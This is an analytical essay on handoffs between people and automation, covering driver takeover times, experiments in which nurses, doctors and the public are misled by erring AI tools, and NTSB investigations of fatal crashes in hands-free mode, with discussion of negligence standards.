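Bainbridge's examples came mostly from industrial plants. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when the process is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. Drivers who learn in cars that do most of the driving could also fail to acquire the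 skills they need to take over.

A person who takes over from a machine needs what psychologists call situation awareness, which means knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a driver taking over from an automated car may have seven seconds. The crew of Air France flight 447 also had to build this awareness quickly when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009.

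As on the ward, telling people to stay alert probably won't work. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Neogi and colleagues add that people are poor passive monitors rather than poor monitors in general, so the design of the job is partly to blame.

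### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to respond to an alert or a hazard, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they were probably in no hurry.

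Holding a phone or another device added an average of 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. They responded 1.41 seconds faster to alerts with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, although few experiments made that comparison.

These averages probably make takeovers look easier than they are. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and their averages left out drivers who never responded. Participants also often got practice that ordinary drivers lack. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands in which each driver took back control nine times after seven-second warnings.

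By contrast, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculate an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars. This time is probably shorter because the drivers were test drivers, whose job is to watch the road.

Takeover time is usually measured up to the driver's first deliberate input, often defined as turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by a tenth of its travel, but steady control comes later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, recorded the eye movements, arm muscles and steering of 15 drivers during emergency takeovers on a test platform. The drivers barely steered during the first second, overshot between about two and six seconds, and then became steadier. Skilled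 drivers' muscle activity settled after 5.8 to 7.2 seconds and novices' after 9.3 to 10.8. Drivers also started steering to avoid the obstacle before they had finished looking around.

Fifteen drivers are too few to estimate these times precisely, but other studies also suggest that a fast response can be a poor one. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues mention several experiments in which drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues report in *Automation Aftereffects* that drivers in simulator studies drove worse after a period of automation, and worse still after a long one. It was unclear how far these findings applied to real roads.

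Longer warnings help, but not consistently. *The Impact of Transition Window Duration on Nominal Transitions of Control* compares warning lengths in a simulator. Drivers resumed control least often with four seconds, but they also did worse with ten seconds than with six, eight or fifteen. Liang and colleagues suggest that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Experiments commonly use seven seconds, and recent ones still use similar warnings, such as five seconds in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* and four or eight in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*.

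### A takeover at 70 mph

A car at 70 mph covers 31.3 metres every second, so a seven-second warning gives the driver 219 metres before the hazard and a ten-second warning gives 313 metres. The table's figure for a slow but normal response is 6.7 seconds, the longest time in an experiment by Melcher and colleagues (2015) that Liang and colleagues include in their review.

| | Time | Distance covered | Left from a 7-second warning | Left from a 10-second warning |
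|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average first response | 2.72 s | 85 m | 134 m | 228 m |
| Slow but normal first response | 6.7 s | 210 m | 9 m | 103 m |
| Slowest novice regains steady control | 10.8 s | 338 m | None | None |

The UK's Highway Code gives the braking distance from 70 mph as 75 metres. With a seven-second warning, the average driver can stop with 59 metres to spare, while the slow driver hits the obstacle at close to full speed. With a ten-second warning, both can stop in time. The slow driver in Melcher's experiment had a ten-second warning, and people tend to respond sooner when they have less time, so the table may overstate the danger of a seven-second warning.

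A normal driver may sometimes run out of time to take over. Yoon and colleagues (2019), also in Liang's review, measured an average takeover time of 2.56 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.10 seconds, for drivers who were having a phone conversation and got a visual alert. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. If they follow a lognormal distribution, which has such a tail, about one takeover in 250 would last more than seven seconds. In a fleet with a million urgent takeovers a year, about 4,000 would last that long.

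This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a small experiment far into the tail of the distribution. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues warn that their data cannot predict crashes, which depend on extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Still, any fixed warning time will be too short for some drivers. If a Level 3 driver was reading, as the car allowed, and responded within the normal range, it is hard to call her careless. A resulting crash would be an interaction harm if the warning also met a reasonable standard. If the manufacturer could have cheaply provided three more seconds, the manufacturer would fail the Hand test.

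Li and colleagues propose a minimum of 4.12 seconds for a driver to take over and avoid an obstacle ahead. They added the average response time of 2.72 seconds to 1.40 seconds, the average time left before a collision when their test drivers took over from cars that had not recognised the obstacle. The total is too uncertain to serve as a legal standard. The drivers had been told to wait until a collision was at most two seconds away, so the 1.40 seconds partly reflects that instruction. Half of all drivers might also take longer than average to respond.

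### Passing a task to a tool or the next shift

People also hand tasks to machines, and the machine may lack information the person had. Suppose a nurse on the invented ward looks after a patient whose heart medicine keeps his pulse slow. If he bleeds internally, his pulse may not rise as another patient's would. The nurse knows this and checks his colour and blood pressure. When she is called to another bed, she leaves the tool to monitor him, but it reads only his pulse and has no access to his drug chart. It works as specified and raises no alarm while he gets worse.

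The information can also be lost between two people. At the end of her shift, the nurse tells her replacement that the monitor has been quiet all day. She knows that a quiet monitor is weak evidence about this patient's condition, but her replacement takes it as good news. A short handover that covers only what the screen shows would leave out this crucial caveat. Bainbridge's operators avoided some of this loss by arriving early and watching the process for themselves.

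Neogi and colleagues describe a related problem, in which one party has the authority to act while another is responsible for the result. The responsible person then has the extra work of monitoring the other party. The nurse at the other bed is still responsible for the patient she left with the tool, but she can't watch both patients.

Larwood and colleagues analyse failures in both directions. Inspired by an incident in December 2023, they imagine an AI tool that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. In the incident, a busy air traffic controller missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after its crew declared a fuel emergency. A tool might have identified the chance, but only if it had data about the emergency. If the controller had to enter the data by hand, he would have had to do so just when he was too busy.

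### Keeping the person engaged

To keep operators ready to take over, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator. Simulators can teach general strategies but cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. She also noted that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

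For cars, regulators rely on monitoring the driver. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision. The car must detect at least two signs from the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate movement. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it requests a takeover. It must also switch off entertainment on its own screens when it requests a takeover. These checks can show that a driver is awake, but she may still not know that there is a lorry beside her.

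Adaptive warnings could give slower drivers more time. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long the driver will take to regain control, then adding a safety margin. In the experiments they compare, the recommended warnings left an average margin of 6 seconds on top of a 2.65-second takeover. To give that much warning at 70 mph, the car would have to detect the problem 271 metres ahead. Longer warnings therefore depend on better sensors as well as better predictions, and they don't help if the car never recognises the hazard.

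Keeping people involved also has benefits. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat variation in how people work as a liability, although their own procedures and automation would seldom work without it. Neogi and colleagues report on major aviation incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases the pilots had no checklist or procedure to follow. People can therefore handle failures that designers did not foresee, but we can't tell from these incidents how often they succeed, since all of them were successes.

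### Removing the handoff

If a machine can safely stop by itself, nobody has to take over in a hurry, though stopping is easier for a car than for an aircraft in flight. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever it cost. If no such response was possible and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system.

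The UN regulation already requires this in part. The car must be able to stop if the driver doesn't respond properly to a request to take over. Its sensors must have a forward range of at least 46 metres, which the car covers in about 2.8 seconds at the regulation's original top speed of 60 km/h. Drivers need about that long on average to take over, which would leave almost no time to brake for an obstacle at that distance, so the car has to handle sudden obstacles itself.

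Removing handoffs would also help other road users. In traffic simulations by Alms, even successful takeovers disrupted dense motorway traffic and increased near-collisions and other signs of crash risk. Spreading out the takeover requests reduced the disruption but did not eliminate it.

Fully driverless cars rely least on a human driver, and EU rules do not require them to monitor whether one is available. The best-known evidence on their safety comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers.

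Critics of such comparisons object that the company is assessing itself and that the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. Human crash rates include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car that beats the average may not beat a sober, alert driver. The mileage is also too small to support firm conclusions about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have only about three over that distance. The comparison is also with ordinary driving, but a manufacturer deciding whether to remove handoffs would want to know how driverless cars compare with Level 2 and Level 3 cars.

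Even so, these objections would have to account for a great deal to reverse an 82% reduction. The reduction is good evidence that removing the driver can prevent many injuries, at least on the kinds of road where Waymo operates. But it also removes someone who might notice what the car has missed. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after several drove into a construction closure, although the company reported no collisions or injuries.

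A hospital has no equivalent of a car pulling over and stopping. A warning tool cannot examine a patient or give a drug, so someone still has to respond to its warnings. A patient who is getting worse still needs care while the system shuts down safely.

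## What have experiments found about people working with AI that errs?

The ward example assumed that nurses who rely on a good tool miss emergencies they would once have caught. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment on a very similar task, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged which intensive-care patients were heading for an emergency, with help from an AI warning tool that was sometimes wrong. The tool's wrong predictions made their judgments much worse, apparently without anyone paying less attention.

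### The Ohio State nurse study

Each participant worked through ten cases from past patients. Every case came with a display of vital signs, lab results and basic facts about the patient. The experimenters compared four versions of the display:

- no AI
- an AI prediction, shown as the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- the prediction and the annotations together

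Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. They did better the more concern they had for patients with emergencies and the less they had for the others. Compared with working without AI, they performed 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

Unlike accuracy, a score built from ratings can fall by more than 100%. Suppose a nurse working alone gives emergency patients a 7 and other patients a 3, a gap of 4 points. If a misleading tool leads her to give the emergencies 4.6 and the others 5.4, the gap becomes −0.8, a fall of 120%. She would do better by tossing a coin. A score that measured her distance from the right answer would also get more than 100% worse if her errors more than doubled. Either way, the nurse has lost both the tool's help and much of the judgment she had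 without it.

The AI struggled with some cases that nurses found easy when they worked alone. When it was wrong about one of these cases, nurses using it tended to get the case wrong too. An engineer who had tested the nurses and the tool separately would have expected them to catch each other's mistakes.

Follow-up analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants could not reliably tell a right prediction from a wrong one, and that the tool changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers don't attribute participants' performance to laziness or to a decision to let the AI do the work. The annotations did not help much, even when the highlighted data contradicted the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says the effect of the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "roundly overwhelmed" that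 of the annotations.

Participants in the experiment had the patient's data in front of them, which the ward's nurses did not, and were still misled. This makes it more plausible that a careful nurse could be misled, and requiring nurses to look at every chart might not be enough. But most participants were undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced nurses would do. Ten cases are also too few for anyone to learn where a tool is weak, or to become complacent as the ward's nurses did over months.

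### Joint Activity Testing

The nurse study used Joint Activity Testing, the method that Woods recommends and that the Ohio State laboratory has been developing since 2020. Testers choose cases that range from easy to hard, including some where the AI does badly, and have people work on them with and without the tool. They then plot how well the person and the tool do together as the cases get harder. Morey and Rayo write in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that the graphs are meant to reveal "brittleness", a collapse in performance when conditions become difficult. They also want to predict how a team will cope with situations that nobody tested.

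The method reports good, mediocre and poor AI performance separately, and the nurse study shows how much an average could have hidden. The midpoints of its ranges are a 60% gain when the AI is most accurate and a 108% loss when it is most misleading. With those figures, if one case in ten were misleading and the rest were accurate, the average would be a gain of about 43%, and it would stay positive until about 36% of cases were misleading. A hospital that saw only the 43% average would buy the tool, perhaps rightly, without learning that its nurses did worse than before on a tenth of their patients.

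Choosing the cases also makes the test smaller. Testers who pick cases where the tool fails don't have to wait for 20,000 patients to pass through the ward. But they have to find out from other records how often such cases occur, because the test can't measure this.

Morey and colleagues acknowledge that Joint Activity Testing is slower and more expensive than testing software alone, which would matter if the law ever required it. They report that every test so far has found significant vulnerabilities. The university promotes the method commercially, so it would be useful for other laboratories to try it.

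### Do teams usually beat people working alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 in Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. The average person with AI therefore did better than about 74% of people without it. But the teams did worse, by 0.23, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

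A hospital deciding whether to give its staff a tool needs the first comparison. The second also matters if the hospital could let the tool work by itself. Interaction harms are measured against how the person would have done without the tool, so the first comparison is more relevant to who gets hurt. Neither average shows how many individual cases went worse than they would have without AI.

Results varied widely and depended a lot on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the team outperformed both, with an average effect size of 0.46. When the AI did better, the team did worse than the AI alone, with an average effect size of 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When it was classifying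 pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, which would mean that human supervision works best on the tasks where people least need the AI's help.

Most of those experiments predate chatbots. The same three researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds and analyses new experiments on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. The system covered 420 papers in October 2026. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports that people with AI beat people without it by 0.53, but that teams fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Newer AI had not changed the pattern.

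In the newer analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI divided the work, but the 2024 analysis had too few such experiments to tell. AI also helped people more when it gave explanations, which had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. These are correlations across very different experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The comparison with AI alone uses only 171 of the 1,955 results.

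### Doctors who get wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ordinary advice, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3% and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

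If the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered scores on each by about 28 points. Real tools are rarely wrong half the time. If the advice were wrong in 2% of cases, the same drop on each would lower the average by about half a point, and a hospital would probably never notice. The trial also had no group without AI. It shows that doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but those given flawed advice might have done just as badly with none.

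To find interaction harms, researchers need to know what each person would have decided alone. The easiest way to learn this is to ask for the person's answer before showing them the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions, saw an AI tool's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their answer. The experimenters added no errors to the tool's answers. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

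In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested a version of GPT-4 they had set up to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Of the 70 American doctors in the trial, 43 wrote down their own diagnosis and next steps before seeing the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI estimate. The table compares these results with the ward example.

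| | Decisions | Better after AI | Worse after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 736 | 110 | 23 |
| Everett and colleagues | 146 | 52 | 12 |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | 560 | 29 | 38 |
| The ward example | 1,000 | 90 | 40 |

In the first two experiments, AI improved more than four decisions for each one it made worse, a better ratio than on the ward. In the pathology experiment, it did more harm than good. Time pressure there did not make experts accept wrong advice more often, but when they did accept it, their estimates were further off. Some of these changes might have happened without AI, since people also change their minds when they look again.

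Other evidence suggests that experts usually resist wrong advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with lung pathologists in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In only 12 of those did pathologists adopt the AI's error and lose accuracy as a result. That is 0.2% of all readings, which is the more useful figure for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool. It is also 10% of the readings where the AI was wrong, which is more useful for judging how well pathologists protect patients from its mistakes.

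Explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. When the doctors in Chanda's study were right and the tool was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no cited source seemed to support the tool, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and questions with a misleading source may also have been harder. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not fix the problem.

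### Were the misled doctors careless?

None of these experiments tested whether a participant met the legal standard of care. The experimenters checked participants' answers against a correct answer, while a court would consider what a reasonable doctor would have done with the same information.

Chanda's results allow a rough attempt at answering the court's question. In 144 cases, the doctor and the tool disagreed, one of them was right, and the doctor thought a source supported the tool. The tool was right in 121 of these cases and the doctor in 23, so a doctor who always switched to the tool's answer would have been right 84% of the time. Switching was therefore a sensible policy, even though it would have changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. Patients harmed by such a policy would be much like the 40 on the ward.

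A court might still expect more than a sensible policy. A careful doctor might read the source closely enough to notice that it doesn't support the answer, or order another test before acting. Participants working from written cases can't examine the patient, ask a colleague or wait an hour to see what happens, and they know that nobody will be hurt. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how often careful doctors would cause harm. But participants also have no other patients waiting, and doctors with a full clinic may check less.

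The share of participants who make a mistake is also some evidence of whether it was careless. In Chanda's study, two-thirds of specialists gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the tool, and it is hard to say that each of them fell below the standard of ordinary specialists. A pathologist who follows an error that most colleagues would have resisted has a weaker defence.

### Members of the public and chatbots

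In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested people without the medical training that helps doctors recognise some bad diagnoses. They gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of ten medical problems and asked what conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had to use one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

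When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher among people without chatbots.

Information got lost in both directions between users and chatbots. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In 7 of those 16, the user added symptoms later. Even when the chatbot did mention a relevant condition, users often left it out of their final answer. Chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were not good at picking the right ones.

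This resembles the nurse who leaves a patient with a tool that can't see his drug chart, except that the users often didn't know which facts mattered, and it is hard to blame people with no medical training for that. It is less clear whether the chatbots fell below a standard. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was wrongly told to lie down in a dark room. A court might well treat the second answer as a defect.

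The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% also overstates what the users lost, because the chatbots working alone received a complete, well-written description that a real patient would seldom provide. The results for choosing care were less worrying, since people with and without chatbots chose correctly about equally often, roughly 43% of the time. The experiment therefore gives no sign that chatbots led people to seek worse care overall.

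Bean and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and chatbots have improved greatly since. Better medical knowledge may not help much, because the chatbots already had most of what they needed, but asking better questions probably would. Developers can't easily check this without real users, because neither scores on medical exam questions nor tests in which another AI played the patient predicted how well people did with the chatbots.

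### Trials in which the team did better

The best evidence that AI can help comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University.

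In a trial of mammography screening, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews these results and the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The final analysis counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include cancers the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was no worse, and it did. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, without more false alarms.

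The trial involved real patients, working radiologists and software erring at its natural rate, so it deserves more weight than experiments with written cases when a hospital is deciding whether to use AI. It also supports the finding that teams do better when they divide the work. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks that detecting the extra cancers is a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused trouble. Sánchez is more cautious, because the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

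But MASAI can't rule out interaction harms. Women screened with AI had 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000. That difference could mean that AI spared 21 women and harmed nobody, or that it spared 61 while another 40 had cancers that a second radiologist would have caught if the software had not given them a low score. Sánchez also describes laboratory studies in which readers became much less accurate when AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. These studies are compatible with MASAI, since a tool that is rarely wrong can mislead radiologists badly when it errs and still help them overall.

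AI has also helped doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the rate was 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without it.

Another study suggests that doctors may lose some skill when they use such tools routinely. The share of patients in whom they found adenomas without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after it came into regular use. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed too. If the effect is real, it lowers the baseline against which interaction harms are counted. Suppose the ward's nurses would now catch only 80% of emergencies without the tool, down from 90%. Of the 100 patients the tool misses, unaided nurses would save 80 instead of 90,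 so the number of interaction harms appears to fall from 40 to 30, even though the same 50 patients still die.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a randomised trial in real clinics. Researchers who read the doctors' notes could do little better than chance at telling which doctors had received help from the chatbot. This suggests that doctors don't always copy what a chatbot gives them, but the trial did not test what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

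### When the AI is better than the expert

In several recent experiments on diagnosis, AI alone did better than doctors, and adding a doctor made its results somewhat worse.

| | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial reviewed by Sánchez | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 87% | 82% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 87% | 85% |
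| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | About 88% | 83% |

The figure of 88% comes from the 192 questions that three of Chanda's doctors rated. In Everett's trial, the gap between AI alone and the teams was small enough to be due to chance. All of these experiments used written cases, which suit a language model because someone has already examined the patient and recorded the relevant facts.

Everett and colleagues used the same cases as the earlier GPT-4 trial and credit their better results to a system designed for collaboration. That is plausible, but their doctors also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

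In their experiment, the doctors' diagnoses also influenced the AI's. When the AI saw a doctor's three initial diagnoses first, its own list contained all of them in 48% of the cases the researchers checked, compared with only 3% when it answered first. It was sometimes influenced even when told to ignore the doctor's answer, and this influence makes a second opinion less likely to catch mistakes in the first.

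If the AI is usually right, doctors can do more damage by ignoring it than by following it. Medical Economics reports that people distrusted and overrode algorithms in about 75% of studies, even after learning that the algorithm was more accurate, and that highly trained experts did so most. Suppose a doctor who would have missed a patient's cancer on her own rejects an AI's correct warning. This is not an interaction harm as defined here, because the patient is no worse off than he would have been without the AI, although he is worse off than he would have been with the AI alone. If AI alone became the usual way to make that diagnosis, it would be the natural baseline, and the same mistake would then count as harm caused by adding a person.

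Some tools already work without a specialist. Sánchez describes an AI system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Working without a specialist removes the risk that a checker will become complacent. But the system still missed about one in eight people with the disease, and a specialist reading the images might have noticed some of them.

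## What do investigated accidents show, and was anyone at fault?

Experiments can show that a tool misleads careful people, but not whether anyone has died as a result. Accident investigators can sometimes reconstruct what a person and a machine each did in the seconds before a death, and courts may then decide who was to blame. Their findings make it possible to check whether real accidents met the three conditions for an interaction harm: the person was careful, the tool met its standards, and the injury depended on the combination of the two.

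None of the accidents below is a clear case of harm in which both the person and the tool met the standard expected of them. In most of them, somebody left out a fairly obvious precaution. The closest case is a collision between two aircraft, but a court convicted four people over it.

### Two crashes in hands-free mode

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was heading east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with its BlueCruise system engaged. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways but requires them to watch the road. A Honda had stopped in the same lane. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid it. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, and the Honda's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined this crash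 and one that happened eight days later in Philadelphia. Its report is *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

A camera on the steering column tracked the Ford driver's gaze. The table shows his last five seconds, with distances calculated from the car's speed.

| Where he looked | For how long | Distance to the Honda when the glance began |
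|---|---|---|
| Navigation screen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| Navigation screen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
| Navigation screen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

He looked at the road for one second out of five. When he first glanced at it, he could still have stopped, but only just. Braking from that speed takes about 85 metres, so he had about a second to realise that the Honda was stationary and press the brake. By his second glance it was too late to stop, though he might have swerved.

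BlueCruise classed him as attentive throughout these five seconds, with medium to high confidence. It warns a driver who looks away for five seconds without a break, and looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds restarts the count. A driver could therefore look away about 96% of the time (5 of every 5.2 seconds) without triggering a warning. This driver had triggered two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, by looking away for longer. The NTSB calculates that his eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

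The Ford Mach-E was unlikely to prevent the crash. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a car, and braking hard for no reason is dangerous in fast traffic. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, but it acts only when the radar and camera together detect an obstacle with high confidence. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to recognise a stationary car at night at highway speed. The main American and European safety tests of the time tested braking for stopped cars only at speeds up to about 50 mph, and the Mach-E had done well in them.

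The NTSB nonetheless named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and traced it to over-reliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. The Honda's position was another, since its driver had nearly four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas law presumes a driver is drunk. Nobody could establish why he had stopped.

The crash fails the first condition of the three-part test. The road was lit and straight, and the Honda was visible for about 12 seconds. A driver further ahead, who had no automation, saw it and changed lanes. The Ford driver got two warnings in half a minute and went back to his screen after each.

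The San Antonio driver's lawyer could reply that he behaved as most people do in such cars. The NTSB cites studies in which drivers using Level 2 systems looked away for longer and did more things unrelated to driving. In another study, drivers using systems that required hands on the wheel got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. The San Antonio driver's last three glances at the screen each lasted no more than two seconds, the maximum that American guidelines recommend. If any competent driver would drift into this pattern, his case starts to resemble that of the nurses on the ward. But the nurses had other patients who needed them, and they had not just been warned that they were neglecting one. The car's owner's manual also included an instruction to watch the road at all times.

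The second condition is harder to judge because Ford made several design choices. Ignoring stationary objects at high speed is defensible, for the same reason a hospital might want a less sensitive alarm, but the 0.2-second reset is harder to defend. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, gives its top ratings only to cars that also warn a driver who has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30. Its count restarts only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver would have set off that warning. Changing the software's timing rule probably costs little per car, which counts against Ford under the Hand test.

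Ford can reply that the version of the Euro NCAP protocol the NTSB cites dates from October 2025, so it is weak evidence of what a careful company would have done with a 2022 model. However, research from 2019 had already linked patterns of repeated glances to disengagement. Ford can also reply that it is unclear whether one more warning would have helped a driver who had just disregarded one. At the time of that warning, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and in plain view, and one proper look would have been enough.

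The Philadelphia crash is a much simpler case. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E on BlueCruise drove at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit and hit a car that had stopped behind a broken-down one. The drivers of both stationary cars died. The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She had probably also been using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators recreated her position in an identical car, its camera classified a person staring at a phone there as looking through the windshield.

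The driver was clearly negligent, and no theory of human-AI teams is needed to show it. But the NTSB also named Ford's design as a contributing factor in this crash, not just the limits of the car's sensors. The car had a feature that could hold its speed near the posted limit, but BlueCruise worked without it, and drivers could set the feature to allow 20 mph over the limit. A careless driver and a questionable design can both cause the same deaths, so fault in one does not excuse the other.

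A clean version of these crashes would depend on how far away the obstacle was when it first became visible. Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph, from which braking takes 75 metres. A driver with full manual control takes 1.5 seconds to react and needs 122 metres to stop. A careful driver supervising a Level 2 system takes 2.72 seconds, the average takeover time in experiments, and needs 160 metres. If the obstacle first becomes visible less than 122 metres away, neither driver can stop in time, and the automation made no difference. If it becomes visible more than 160 metres away, both can. The crash is an interaction harm only if the obstacle first becomes visible between those two distances, a stretch the car covers in 1.2 seconds.

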